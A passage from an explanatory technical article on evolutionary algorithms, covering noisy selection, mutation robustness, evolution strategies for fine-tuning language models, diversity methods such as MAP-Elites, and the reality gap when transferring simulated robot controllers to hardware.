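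Stopping at 17 or 18 gives the highest average score. Another roll adds 17/6 points on average (the sum of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6, divided by six) and has a one-in-six chance of losing the current total, so the average gain equals the average loss when the total is 17. But stopping at 11 gives the highest median score, and stopping at 42 gives the highest score that an agent can reach in one game out of ten.

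Goschin and colleagues proved that in an infinitely large population, roulette-wheel selection favours the agent with the highest average score, while truncation favours the agent with the highest score at the cut-off percentile. Keeping the top half therefore selects for the highest median, and keeping the top 10% selects for the highest 90th percentile, a score an agent reaches only in its luckiest tenth of games. In simulations with populations of 100 and three kinds of agent, which stopped at 10, 16 or 22, keeping the top 50% consistently produced the cautious agents that stopped at 10, and keeping the top 10% produced the reckless ones that stopped at 22. Roulette-wheel selection strongly favoured agents that stopped at 16.

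Tournaments of two had no stable winner. An agent that stops at 16 beats one that stops at 10 in 53.5% of games, 22 beats 16 in 50.4%, and 10 beats 22 in 54.8%. In the infinite-population model, the three types rise and fall in turn, even though the agents don't interact and the game stays the same.

A designer who wants a good average should therefore be careful about combining strict truncation with single episodes. Averaging each agent's score over many games would reduce the luck in the ranking. It would also bring each strategy's measured scores closer to its average, so truncation would favour totals near 17 or 18 as well.

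### More episodes or more agents

Extra episodes have to come from somewhere, and with a fixed budget they usually mean fewer agents. Suppose a generation can afford 1,000 episodes and the designer wants 10 parents, with the same noise as before. (The large-population values of selection intensity, which the table uses, are slightly too high for the smallest populations.)

| Agents | Episodes each | Fraction kept | True gain |
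|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1% | 0.84 |
| 200 | 5 | 5% | 1.23 |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 1.27 |
| 50 | 20 | 20% | 1.16 |
| 20 | 50 | 50% | 0.73 |

Running anywhere from 5 to 20 episodes per agent achieves more than 90% of the best gain. If the noise in one episode were only as large as the true differences between agents, about two episodes each would be best.

The episode budget could also be spread over more generations. With 100 agents and the top 20% kept, one generation with 10 episodes per agent gains 1.02. Ten generations with one episode per agent use the same number of episodes and gain 0.44 each, or 4.4 in total, if copies inherit their parents' full advantage and mutation restores the same spread of quality every time. Real populations rarely meet both conditions, so 4.4 is too high. Still, running more generations can be a better use of episodes than scoring agents precisely when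 new agents are easy to produce. Precise scoring makes more sense when each new agent takes a lot of work, for example because someone has to build its body.

Experiments with simulated robots also gave mixed results. Carvalho and Nolfi (2022), in *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics*, evolved neural networks that made five robots walk or hop, starting every episode from a slightly different posture. They scored each network on 1, 2, 3, 5 or 10 episodes and ran each setting ten times. More episodes improved the hopper, the four-legged ant and the humanoid, made no significant difference to the half-cheetah, and made the two-legged walker worse. However, runs with 10 episodes per network received ten times as many simulation steps as runs with one. Repeated episodes would have compared less favourably if every run had received the same number of steps.

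Carvalho and Nolfi suggest that averaging many episodes can favour mediocre but reliable behaviour, and that some randomness in selection helps a population leave a poor solution. They found support for the second idea when the score included a bonus for staying upright. Most of the robots learned to stand still and collect the bonus, but strong random disturbances to the motors made this less likely. Robots evolved with strong disturbances also performed better when tested with weak ones. However, the algorithm was an evolution strategy, which combines information from the whole population into one update, so errors in individual scores partly cancel. Such errors may have more effect in truncation selection, which copies a few winners directly.

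### Scoring survivors again

When an agent survives into the next generation, the algorithm can keep using its old score or evaluate the agent again at every comparison. *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013) calls these options single evaluation and re-evaluation. Re-evaluation seems safer, because one lucky episode could otherwise protect a bad agent for a long time.

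*Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (Antipov and Doerr, 2024) shows that scoring a parent again in every round can be much worse than keeping its first score. It analyses an algorithm that keeps one parent, makes one mutated copy per round, and replaces the parent if the copy scores at least as well. The agents are strings of n bits, scored by the number of ones before the first zero, and noise sometimes flips a random bit before scoring. With re-scoring, the algorithm remains efficient only if the noise rate is at most of the order of (ln n)/n², a limit that shrinks quickly as strings get longer. Without re-scoring, it tolerates constant noise rates, which don't have to shrink with string length. For 100 bits and one-bit mutations, the upper bound on the expected number of rounds without re-scoring is 10,000 when there is no noise and about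 60,000 when noise affects half of all scorings.

Re-evaluation does damage there because each new measurement replaces the old one. Suppose the parent has 90 leading ones, and noise flips its tenth bit while it is being scored. Its score drops to 9, a much worse copy can replace it, and the progress is lost. A score that is too high does less harm, since mutation soon produces a copy whose true score is that high.

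This last step depends on mutation making larger differences than noise does, as Antipov and Doerr point out, and that may not hold in robotics. In the example with noise of 3 per episode, the best of 100 agents scored on one episode would appear to lead the population by about 7.9 but would really lead by about 0.8. Mutation is unlikely to produce an agent that really is 7.9 better, so the scores that beat the old one will mostly be lucky too. Remeasuring the survivor and averaging all its results avoids this, as well as the sudden losses that come from relying on the latest measurement alone.

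Robots that evolve while they work especially need such checks. They cannot return to a standard starting position for each new controller, so a good controller may start in a bad situation left by the previous one. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (2017) describes a scheme that gives promising controllers a chance of being tested again, so the extra episodes go where a false high score would do the most harm. It also notes that running similar controllers on several robots at once removes some of the noise without repeated tests.

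Racing methods extend this idea. *Hoeffding and Bernstein Races for Selecting Policies* describes races that keep testing candidates until their ranking is sufficiently certain. Clear winners and losers need few episodes, and the remaining episodes go to agents near the cut-off. Two nearly equal agents can take a very large number of episodes to separate, because halving the difference between them roughly quadruples the number needed. A race therefore needs a limit on episodes, and choosing arbitrarily between agents that are almost equally good loses little. Jaśkowski and Kotłowski study adaptive testing for choosing a single agent at the end of a run, where the usual practice is to test every candidate equally often and take the one with the highest average.

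### When strong selection pays

The obvious argument for strong selection is speed, which matters most when good agents are fragile. Mutation and crossover spoil some copies of a good agent, so its type keeps growing only if the number of copies per generation, multiplied by the fraction that stay intact, exceeds one. With two copies, the type can survive losing up to half of them. With five, as under truncation at 20%, it can survive losing up to 80%. Goldberg and Deb give the example of Genitor, an algorithm that replaces the worst agents one at a time and can multiply the best type by as much as 7.4 per generation. At that rate, the type can still spread after losing 86% of its copies.

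Strong selection also keeps a population from running more episodes on agents that have failed. A network that has diverged or a robot that falls over at once will rarely look good by luck, because the gap between failure and ordinary performance is usually far larger than the noise. But weak selection is enough to remove these failures. Discarding the bottom 20% and using the rest as parents has a selection intensity of only 0.35. A designer can therefore discard agents that have plainly failed and select only weakly among those that work, where a few lucky episodes could decide the ranking.

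Goldberg and Deb warn that strong selection can cause premature convergence, in which a population settles on one type before it has found the best one. Suppose an agent moves its legs very well but turns poorly. Strong selection will copy both traits, and better ways of turning may disappear along with the agents that had them. Mutation can restore a single lost component fairly quickly, but the expected wait grows exponentially with the number of components that must reappear together. Goldberg and Deb think it makes some sense to start with weak selection and strengthen it gradually, so that the population converges on its most important features before the minor ones. The opposite approach, selecting hard and relying on mutation to replace what was lost, works well on easy problems.

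Noise in the scores strengthens the case against strong selection. If the top-scoring agent ranks first by luck and the takeover time is short, its descendants fill the population before later measurements can reveal the mistake. Population-based training carries the same risk when it copies the weights of the leading networks too often.

### How trouble shows

Variety falls under any selection method, even when all agents are equally good, because some leave more copies than others by chance. *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms* (Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini, 2025) studies this effect, known as genetic drift or selection noise, under roulette-wheel, ranking and tournament selection. A simple calculation shows how much the method matters. If 100 equally good agents get the same score and a roulette wheel picks the parents, the chance that two agents descend from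 different members of the original population halves in about 69 generations. If random errors decide the ranking and the top 20 leave five copies each, it halves in about 17. An engineer can track the loss by recording every agent's parent and counting how many original lineages survive. The warning sign is a rapid fall in that count without a matching improvement in retested scores, which suggests that the population is losing variety to luck.

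The other sign is a large drop in the winners' lead when they are measured again on fresh episodes. Some drop is normal. In the example with 10 episodes per agent, the lead of the selected 20% should fall from 1.93 to about 1.02. The ratio of the second lead to the first estimates how much of the apparent gain was real, provided the population mean is also measured again on fresh episodes. Carvalho and Nolfi use a related check that needs only rankings. They score the whole population twice, average how far each agent's rank changes, and compare the result with the change expected from random rankings. By this measure, the signal in their scores ranged from 25% for the hopper down to 3% for the humanoid. Evolution still produced effective walking or hopping in every robot except the humanoid, which mostly succeeded after they reduced the variation in its starting posture. They conclude that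 noisy rankings are a reason to intervene mainly when the population has also stopped improving.

The two signs are connected, because a population that has lost variety has fewer real differences to select. If the standard deviation of true quality in the same example fell from 1 to 0.5, the winners' measured lead over the population would fall only from 1.93 to 1.50, but their true lead would fall from 1.02 to 0.33. Nearly four fifths of their measured lead would disappear on the next measurement.

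## How much to mutate, and how to keep the population varied

Mutation restores the variety that selection removes, but it also damages good agents. Larger or more frequent random changes increase variety but leave fewer copies that still work. The number that still work also depends on the agent, so agents with the same score can have different numbers of working descendants.

### Sharp peaks and flat peaks

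Engineers often picture the scores of all possible parameter settings as a landscape, with good settings as peaks. Suppose one type of agent sits on a sharp peak. It scores 10, but its weights are so finely balanced that only 30% of its mutated offspring still function. Another type sits on a flat peak, where it scores 5 and 80% of its offspring function. Offspring that function score the same as their parent, and the rest score zero. Under roulette-wheel selection, the number of working offspring is proportional to

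effective value = score × fraction of offspring that function

The sharp peak gives 10 × 0.3 = 3 and the flat one gives 5 × 0.8 = 4, so the type on the flat peak spreads even though its score is half as high. If it starts as 1% of the working agents, it first exceeds half of them in the 16th generation.

Mutational robustness is an agent's ability to keep working after random changes to its parameters. *Evolution of mutational robustness* (Wilke and Adami, 2003) describes growth by the same product and assumes that the working fraction falls exponentially as the mutation rate rises. Halving the mutation rate then replaces each fraction with its square root, which reverses the result.

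| Mutation rate | Sharp peak: working offspring | Sharp peak: effective value | Flat peak: working offspring | Flat peak: effective value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10.0 | 100% | 5.0 |
| Half the original | 55% | 5.5 | 89% | 4.5 |
| 71% of the original | 43% | 4.3 | 85% | 4.3 |
| Original | 30% | 3.0 | 80% | 4.0 |
| Double the original | 9% | 0.9 | 64% | 3.2 |

A single flat-peak agent can start the change. In a population on the sharp peak at the original mutation rate, 70% of the agents are broken and the average score is 3. A flat-peak agent that scores 5 therefore leaves 1.67 offspring on average, of which 1.33 work, while a working sharp-peak agent leaves 3.33, of which only 1 works. The flat-peak agent's line may still die out by chance in the first few generations.

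Strict truncation can prevent this change. If the algorithm keeps the top 20% and copies each survivor five times, the working sharp-peak agents outrank all the flat-peak agents and leave 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 working copies each, so the sharp type takes over. If it keeps the top 50% and copies each survivor twice, the working sharp-peak agents leave only 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 working copies each, and the sharp type dies out. Carrying over an unmutated copy of the best agent also protects the sharp peak.

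Above a mutation rate called the error threshold, copying errors destroy a good type faster than selection can multiply it. If broken offspring score 1 instead of 0, and further mutation cannot make them worse, a type persists only while its effective value exceeds 1. The sharp type reaches this limit at 1.9 times the original mutation rate, and the flat type at 7.2 times. *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* distinguishes the error threshold from the critical mutation rate, at which a population can no longer stay on a high peak but can still stay on a flatter one. In the table, the critical rate is 71% of the original rate.

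### Survival of the flattest

Wilke, Adami and others published a test of this effect in 2001, under the name "survival of the flattest". They used digital organisms, the self-copying programs that Ofria also studied. Forty strains evolved for 1,000 generations in two environments that were identical except that one had four times the mutation rate of the other. The strains from the low-mutation environment tended to copy themselves faster. The experimenters then took the 12 pairs with the largest differences in speed and had the two strains in each pair compete at various mutation rates. The faster strain's advantage was at least 50% in every pair and more than tenfold in two. In all 12 pairs, the faster strain won at low mutation rates, but the slower strain drove it to extinction at high rates.

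Robustness can therefore outweigh even a large difference in speed, although the result can't show how often this happens because of how the pairs were chosen. Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005), in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, repeated the competitions and confirmed the effect under the original conditions. But the critical mutation rate depended on the random priorities the simulator initially gave the organisms. When they drew new priorities for every competition, the average critical rate rose from about 1.4 mutations per genome to 2.0, and one of the 12 pairs showed no clear pattern. Designers should therefore measure the critical rate for each system rather than borrow a value from another.

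Wilke and Adami do not know exactly what made the slower strains robust, but they suggest redundancy and the loss of highly optimised functions, changes that typically reduce speed. Neural networks can also become more robust to mutation. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, networks copied themselves under a high mutation rate, and the proportion of new mutations that were lethal fell as they evolved.

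### How an evolution strategy uses perturbed copies

An evolution strategy, the method that Milano and Nolfi compared with PPO, makes tolerance of random changes part of what it optimises. It keeps one central network. In each round it makes N copies, adds random noise to every weight of each copy, scores them, and moves the centre towards the copies that scored well:

new weights = old weights + α × average of (standardised score × noise)

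Here α is the step size, and the standardised score is a copy's score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. Four copies of a network with two weights might give these results:

| Copy | Score | Standardised score | Noise in weight 1 | Noise in weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.26 | +1.2 | −0.7 |
| 2 | 5 | −0.63 | −0.4 | +0.9 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.63 | +0.5 | +1.1 |
| 4 | 4 | −1.26 | −1.3 | +0.2 |

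The products average 0.93 for the first weight and −0.25 for the second. With α = 0.05, the first weight rises by 0.047 and the second falls by 0.013. If the second weight has no effect on the score, it moved by chance. Using more copies would make these chance movements smaller.

*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) points out that this procedure raises the average score of the whole cloud of copies, which does not always raise the score of the central network. In one of its two-parameter examples, high scores formed a ring around a hole where the score was lowest. When the noise was large, the centre settled in the hole because the copies around it landed on the ring. An engineer who plans to deploy the central network should therefore test it separately.

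Lehman and colleagues then tested whether an evolution strategy finds more robust networks in practice. They trained ten controllers for a simulated humanoid with each of three methods: an evolution strategy, a genetic algorithm with truncation selection, and TRPO, a policy-gradient method. All the controllers scored about 6,000. They then made 1,000 noisy versions of each controller and divided the median score of these versions by the original's score. The evolution strategy's controllers kept significantly more of their score than the others (p < 0.01). The genetic algorithm's controllers kept the least, even when the noise was no larger than in their own training, which used about a ninth as much noise as the evolution strategy.

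The genetic algorithm's result shows that mutation alone does not make a population robust. Strict selection may be part of the reason. The algorithm kept the top 5%, so each survivor left about 20 copies, and a type could persist even if mutation ruined almost 95% of its copies. The test also favoured the evolution strategy, because it used the same size of noise as the strategy's training. Lehman and colleagues leave open whether the strategy's networks also cope better with noise in the environment or with new opponents.

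### Evolution strategies for language models

Evolution strategies once seemed impractical for language models because the models have so many weights. Earlier versions used 10,000 copies or more per round for networks with at most a few million weights. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of models with up to 8 billion parameters using only 30 copies per round. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. Evolution strategies raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters from 10.0% to 60.5%, while the best reinforcement learning run reached 32.5%.

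Part of the evolution strategy's lead over GRPO may come from a weak GRPO baseline. On the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, Qiu and colleagues reached 37.3% with their evolution strategy and 14.8% with GRPO. On the same model, Abdi and colleagues reached 53.0% with an evolution strategy and 56.4% with GRPO. They suggest that differences in implementation, hyperparameters or evaluation could explain the disagreement.

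The loss of earlier skills that Abdi and colleagues reported has also been disputed. They measured it with one model and one test, HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. While the model trained on Countdown with the evolution strategy, its HellaSwag accuracy fell to about 10% below its best level. Most of the improvement on Countdown came in the first 200 or so rounds, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after that, with almost no further gain on Countdown.

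Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on four tasks in turn. Its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, the evolution strategy did better, with a rise from 79.7% to 81.9% against a fall to 78.4%. Hoy and colleagues explain the losses by the chance movement of weights that hardly affect the task. Over many rounds this movement becomes a random walk, and the expected distance from the starting weights follows

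distance² = α² × rounds × number of weights / N

With their settings of α = 0.00075, 30 copies and about 4 billion weights, the formula gives a distance of 87 after 100 rounds and 173 after 400. They measured 87.3 and 173.0, compared with 1.0 and 1.8 for GRPO. A typical weight had moved by only about 0.001 after 100 rounds, but the distance combines the movements of all 4 billion or so weights.

If the random walk causes the losses, larger populations should reduce them. Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*. They work at the laboratory that proposed the method, so they have an interest in the answer. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown and measured six other skills, averaging over three runs:

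| Copies per round | Change on Countdown (percentage points) | Average change on other skills |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | +45.3 | −5.2 |
| 128 | +48.6 | −0.6 |
| 256 | +48.4 | +0.3 |

More copies require more computation, so Schweighofer and colleagues also propose anchored weight decay, which pulls the weights back towards their starting values during training. They report similar benefits from it with much less computation.

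They also object to the word "forgetting", because in one run HellaSwag accuracy fell by 8 points over the first 300 rounds and then returned to its original level. But a random walk can remove a skill again as easily as it restores it, so a developer cannot rely on the skill having recovered when training stops. Their stronger objection is that GRPO can also damage earlier skills. When they trained with it on logic problems, the model became much worse at school mathematics. Across all their settings, though, the median change in earlier skills was −2.5 points for the evolution strategy with 30 copies and +0.3 for GRPO.

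Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, instead attribute the earlier losses to overfitting on small training sets. With settings they consider appropriate, models largely kept their other skills even though their weights had changed a lot. But Schweighofer and colleagues used only 200 training examples throughout, and the losses still nearly disappeared with more copies, so overfitting can hardly be the whole explanation. An evolution strategy favours robustness only in the skill it scores, so training on Countdown gives low scores to copies that get worse at Countdown but not to copies that get worse at HellaSwag.

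Evolution strategies may preserve a greater variety of answers than GRPO. Ba and colleagues counted how many problems a model solved in at least one of several attempts. GRPO improved the first attempt more. But in 15 of 18 comparisons in the easier of their two settings, GRPO-trained models solved fewer problems than the original model when given 16 or 32 attempts. The evolution strategy improved the average result both for one attempt and for many.

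### Fitness sharing and novelty search

The copies in an evolution strategy all surround one centre, so they explore only one solution. To keep several solutions, an algorithm must stop copies of the best one from replacing the others. Fitness sharing does this by dividing each agent's score by the number of agents similar to it. The usual version counts close neighbours fully and more distant ones partly, up to a chosen radius. Suppose 100 agents occupy two peaks with scores of 10 and 5, and mutation does no damage. Under ordinary roulette-wheel selection, a population that starts evenly split has more than 99% of its agents on the higher peak after seven generations. With sharing, the numbers settle at about 67 and 33, because the shared scores, 10/67 and 5/33, are then almost equal.

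Fitness sharing needs no extra episodes, but it needs a measure of similarity and a radius, and both are hard to choose for large neural networks. The algorithm must also compare every pair of agents, or 4,950 pairs in a population of 100. The population has to be large enough, because a third peak with a score of 0.1 would be allotted less than one agent out of 100, and the agents there would soon disappear. Sharing also works poorly with tournaments, where a tiny difference between shared scores decides the winner. Population-based training can protect variety more simply by dividing the networks into sub-populations.

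Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed, ignores the score. It ranks agents by how much their behaviour differs from that of other agents, usually by the average distance to the nearest behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones. Suppose robots have to reach the exit of a maze, and a dead end passes close to the exit. Selecting the robots that finish closest to the exit will fill the dead end with robots. Under novelty search, a robot that stops there ranks high only until several others have done so. After that, a robot that turns back and reaches an unexplored corridor ranks higher, even though it finishes further from the exit.

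The designer must decide which differences count as novel, and searching the archive takes longer as it grows. More seriously, the ranking does not reward good performance. In a walled maze, a robot eventually runs out of new places to stop, but in open space it could keep finding them forever without approaching the goal.

### MAP-Elites and the damaged robot

MAP-Elites keeps both variety and quality by making agents compete only with others that behave similarly. Mouret and Clune introduced it in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) as a simpler alternative to earlier methods, including one that combined novelty search with local competition. A designer who wants a variety of gaits for a six-legged robot could use it as follows:

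1. Choose the features that distinguish one gait from another, such as the proportion of time that each foot touches the ground. Dividing each of the six proportions into five levels gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells.
2. Run some random controllers, measure their speed and features, and store the fastest one in each cell.
3. Pick a stored controller at random, copy it and mutate the copy.
4. Run the copy to find its speed and its cell.
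5. Store the copy if its cell is empty or if it is faster than the controller already there. Otherwise discard it.
6. Repeat the last three steps until the episodes run out.

A gait that barely uses the left front leg might be only half as fast as the best gait. Truncation selection would discard it, but MAP-Elites keeps it as long as no faster gait uses the legs in the same way. Takeover time does not apply, because copies of the best controller can replace others only in the cells where they land.

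Cully and his co-workers used a stored repertoire of this kind in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014). Before damaging the robot, they computed a map that predicted the performance of thousands of behaviours. The damaged robot then took less than two minutes to find a behaviour that worked, without diagnosing what had broken or needing a plan prepared for that type of damage.

The robot could search so quickly because it learned about many gaits from each trial. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) describes a search in which a statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts how well each gait will perform, and a procedure called Bayesian optimisation uses the predictions to choose the next trial. Suppose the stored gait with the highest predicted speed, 0.30 metres per second, reaches only 0.05 on the damaged robot.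 The model also lowers its predictions for similar gaits, so the robot skips them and tries a different kind of gait, with a predicted speed of 0.22. If that gait reaches 0.20 and no remaining prediction is much higher, the robot can stop searching.

The repertoire must contain a behaviour that works on the damaged body. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* notes that behaviours that are good for an intact robot often still work after damage, but mainly in complex robots, such as humanoids and many-legged robots. A Khepera with a broken wheel would have far fewer alternatives.

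The main drawback of MAP-Elites is the number of episodes it needs. If each of the 15,625 cells needs 100 attempts at ten seconds each, filling the map takes about 181 days of robot time, and a seventh feature with five levels would multiply that by five. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, try to reduce the number of attempts, starting from the idea that the best controllers in different cells probably have much in common, even when their behaviour differs. *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017) combines MAP-Elites with a surrogate model, which predicts scores so that fewer candidates need a full test.

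### When variety does not help

If one good solution is easy to reach and conditions will not change, variety mostly wastes episodes, and it works better to concentrate on the best agents. MAP-Elites could still be worth using on a harder problem, since a mediocre agent in one cell may lead to an excellent one in another. Mouret and Clune describe it as a powerful optimiser for this reason, but warn readers not to draw firm conclusions from their preliminary data.

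Variety in the wrong features doesn't help either. A map of gaits that use the legs differently may contain a replacement for a gait that relied on a now-broken leg, but it protects less against a faulty sensor if every controller in the map depends on that sensor. An engineer can check this early by building a small map, imposing a few likely failures and counting how many of the stored agents still work.

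Noisy scores can also make a repertoire look better than it is, because each cell keeps its highest score, which is often a lucky one. Cells that receive more attempts will have larger errors, so a robot searching the repertoire after damage may try the wrong gaits first. Retesting the stored agents corrects this but requires still more episodes.

High mutation rates can create variety that selection cannot use. In the sharp-peak population at the original mutation rate, the agents differ widely from one another, but 70% of them are broken. An engineer who tracks variety should therefore measure it only among the agents that still work.

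## Selecting in a simulator for use in the world

An agent that works under the conditions it was selected in may still fail elsewhere. This is a risk for evolved robot controllers, which engineers usually select in a simulator, mainly because it is faster. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) points out that Floreano and Mondada's corridor experiment, which ran on the physical robot, took 65 hours for 100 generations. Harder behaviours may need thousands of generations. But every simulator is inaccurate somewhere, and the score does not show where. Behaviour that relies on a regularity in the simulator will spread through the population if it raises the score, whether or not that regularity exists outside the simulator. The difference this causes between simulated and physical performance is called the reality gap.

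### A circuit that depended on its chip

The same dependence can arise without a simulator. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, evolved a circuit to distinguish 1 kHz and 10 kHz tones on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells a computer can rewire. Thompson gave it a 10-by-10 block of cells and no clock, the steady pulse that normally keeps digital circuits in time. A computer loaded each candidate onto the chip and scored its output, and after a few thousand generations the best circuit separated the tones almost perfectly. Some of its cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit got worse when Thompson held them at a fixed value. They probably influenced their neighbours through physical effects that chip designers try to suppress.

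When Thompson loaded the same design into a different block of the same chip, its fitness fell by about 7%. Further evolution at the new position restored it within about 100 generations. The circuit also worked properly only over a range of about 10 °C, roughly the range of temperatures during its evolution.

Jakobi cites Thompson's work as an example of how evolution on real hardware can produce reliable behaviour that depends on any aspect of the surroundings, including those the experimenter never thought of. The physical effects in this case were real, not errors, but they were different a few millimetres away. Testing on real hardware therefore does not guarantee robust behaviour if the hardware and its surroundings stay the same throughout selection.

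### Why the gap can widen with more generations

Simulators produce effects that do not occur in the real world. In *20 Years of Reality Gap*, Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis (2017) describe simulated robots that "explode" when their joints separate, which throws the body forward at high speed and earns a high score for locomotion. Their team tried three physics engines, but none made the simulation notably more accurate, and all of them left a reality gap.

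Running more simulated episodes doesn't remove these errors. A lucky start helps a controller once, but a flaw in the simulated friction helps the same controller every time. As with noisy scores, the real share of a gain from selection is the true variance divided by the measured variance. If real performance has a standard deviation of 1 across the population, and an independent simulator error has one of 0.5, that share is

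1² / (1² + 0.5²) = 80%

If the agents become more alike and the standard deviation of their real performance falls to 0.25, the real share falls to 20%. The gap would then widen much faster in later generations than in earlier ones, even with the same simulator.

Real performance still rises in this model, only more slowly. It declines only if the changes that exploit the simulator also damage real behaviour, as when a leaping gait is faster in simulation but makes the physical robot fall over. Delhaisse, Francesca and Kerdoncuff (2016) looked for such a decline in software for robot swarms, and report that past a certain amount of design effort, further optimisation in simulation makes the robots perform worse in reality. They call this overdesign, by analogy with overfitting in machine learning. The amount will differ between tasks and simulators, so a designer has to find it with physical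 tests.

### Minimal simulations

If the trouble comes from regularities that exist only in the simulator, a designer can try to remove them by making them unreliable. Jakobi's method, which is built on this idea, starts by dividing the simulation into two parts. The base set consists of the interactions between robot and environment that the behaviour needs, such as how the wheels respond to motor signals. The designer models these only roughly. The implementation aspects are everything else, which the simulation needs in order to run but which has no basis in reality.

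Implementation aspects can be hard to spot. Suppose a real sensor returns values between 0 and 13 when it points in a certain direction. A simulator could return 7 every time, or spread its values evenly over the range. Unless the real sensor's values follow the same pattern, that pattern is an implementation aspect, and a controller could come to depend on it.

A controller will transfer if it is base set exclusive, meaning that it depends only on the base set, and base set robust, meaning that it tolerates inaccuracies in the designer's model of the base set. To make controllers base set exclusive, the designer varies every implementation aspect so widely that no controller can use it and still score well on every trial. To make them base set robust, the designer varies the base set by small amounts. Each controller's fitness is its average score over several trials, so selection favours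 controllers that succeed under all the variations.

The variation has to come between trials, because noise at the same level in every trial is a regularity that controllers can exploit. In earlier experiments by Jakobi and others, the simulation was noisier than reality, and some controllers evolved to use the extra noise. They scored reliably in simulation but failed badly on the robot.

Jakobi tested the method on a Khepera in a T-shaped maze. As the robot drove down the first corridor, it passed a light on one side. At the junction it had to turn towards the side where the light had been, so it needed some form of memory. The simulation took about 300 lines of code and contained no T-maze, only a straight corridor. After a certain distance, the program removed the robot from the corridor, rotated it by 90 degrees and put it in the middle of a second one. From the robot's position this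 looked much like arriving at a junction, except that there was a continuous wall behind it where the real maze has an opening. The program therefore varied the sensor readings from that part of the wall: in some trials they were high, in others low or completely random. It also varied these features:

| Feature | Range between trials |
|---|---|
| Width of the corridors | 13 to 23 cm |
| Starting direction | up to 22.5° to either side |
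| Length of the first corridor | 40 to 60 cm |
| Length of the lit section | 2 to 12 cm |
| Distance at which infrared sensors begin to respond | 7.1 to 10.1 cm |
| Distance at which they reach their maximum | 4.1 to 6.1 cm |

The two sensor distances belonged to the base set and varied by less than 20% around the middle of their ranges. A random offset to the wheel speeds also made the simulated robot drift to one side by a different amount in each trial.

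Good networks evolved within about 1,000 generations. Each generation produced 100 offspring, and the program scored each offspring and both its parents on ten trials of 15 seconds. Over 1,000 generations, that is 45 million seconds, or 17 months, of robot time, which the computer simulated in about four hours. Jakobi then loaded one typical network onto a physical Khepera robot and ran 60 trials in corridors 11, 18 and 23 cm wide. The robot turned the correct way in all 60, even though the narrowest corridor was narrower than any in the simulation.

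That is strong evidence for this one network, but the task was simple and the robot well understood. A harder test was an eight-legged robot driven by 16 motors. Predicting what happens when its legs collide or its belly drags along the floor would require a very complicated simulator. In *Running Across the Reality Gap*, Jakobi avoided this problem by modelling the robot accurately only while it walks properly. The simulator is unrealistic for a controller that tangles the robot's legs, but that controller scores poorly anyway, so the inaccuracy does no harm. Jakobi reports that the evolved walking transferred perfectly. However, the approach requires the designer to know in advance what successful behaviour looks like, and it rules out any good solution that depends on something outside the base set.

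### Selecting for transfer

The transferability approach of Koos, Mouret and Doncieux leaves the simulator unchanged and learns where it is accurate. As Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis describe it, the experimenters occasionally try a controller on the physical robot while evolution runs in simulation, and record how far its performance differs from the simulator's prediction. A learning algorithm uses these results to predict how accurate the simulator will be for other controllers, based on descriptions of their simulated behaviour. Selection then uses two scores, simulated fitness and predicted transfer.

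Suppose three gaits have these scores:

| Gait | Simulated speed (m/s) | Predicted error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.10 |

B is better than C on both scores, so the algorithm discards C. It keeps A and B because each is better than the other on one score. The engineer would choose B for deployment because it should reach at least 0.27 m/s, while A might reach only 0.10 m/s.

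Learning where a simulator fails takes less data than correcting it. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis give the example of 20 physical experiments, which are far too few to model an effect the simulator omits, such as air resistance. But many behaviours that exploit a simulator, such as exploding joints and impossible jumps, are easy to recognise. On a four-legged robot, the simulated and real fitness of high-performing gaits evolved with this approach differed by less than 10%. The difference was more than 100% for the best gait transferred from ordinary simulated evolution.

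So the simulator was already accurate for some good gaits, and ordinary selection had moved the population away from them. But the algorithm also avoids gaits that would work well in reality but that the simulator simulates inaccurately. Unlike minimal simulations, it also needs a physical robot during evolution.

### Twenty robots and nine methods

Each of these successes involved a single robot and a method designed for transfer. In *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021) tested how well standard methods transfer when nobody adapts them to the task. They compared nine versions of neuro-evolution, from a basic algorithm called EvoStick to several sophisticated ones, on five missions for a swarm of 20 small wheeled robots. In one mission the robots had to gather on a black patch of floor,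 and in another they had to travel back and forth between food sources and a nest. Each method produced ten controllers per mission, using 200,000 simulation runs for each controller.

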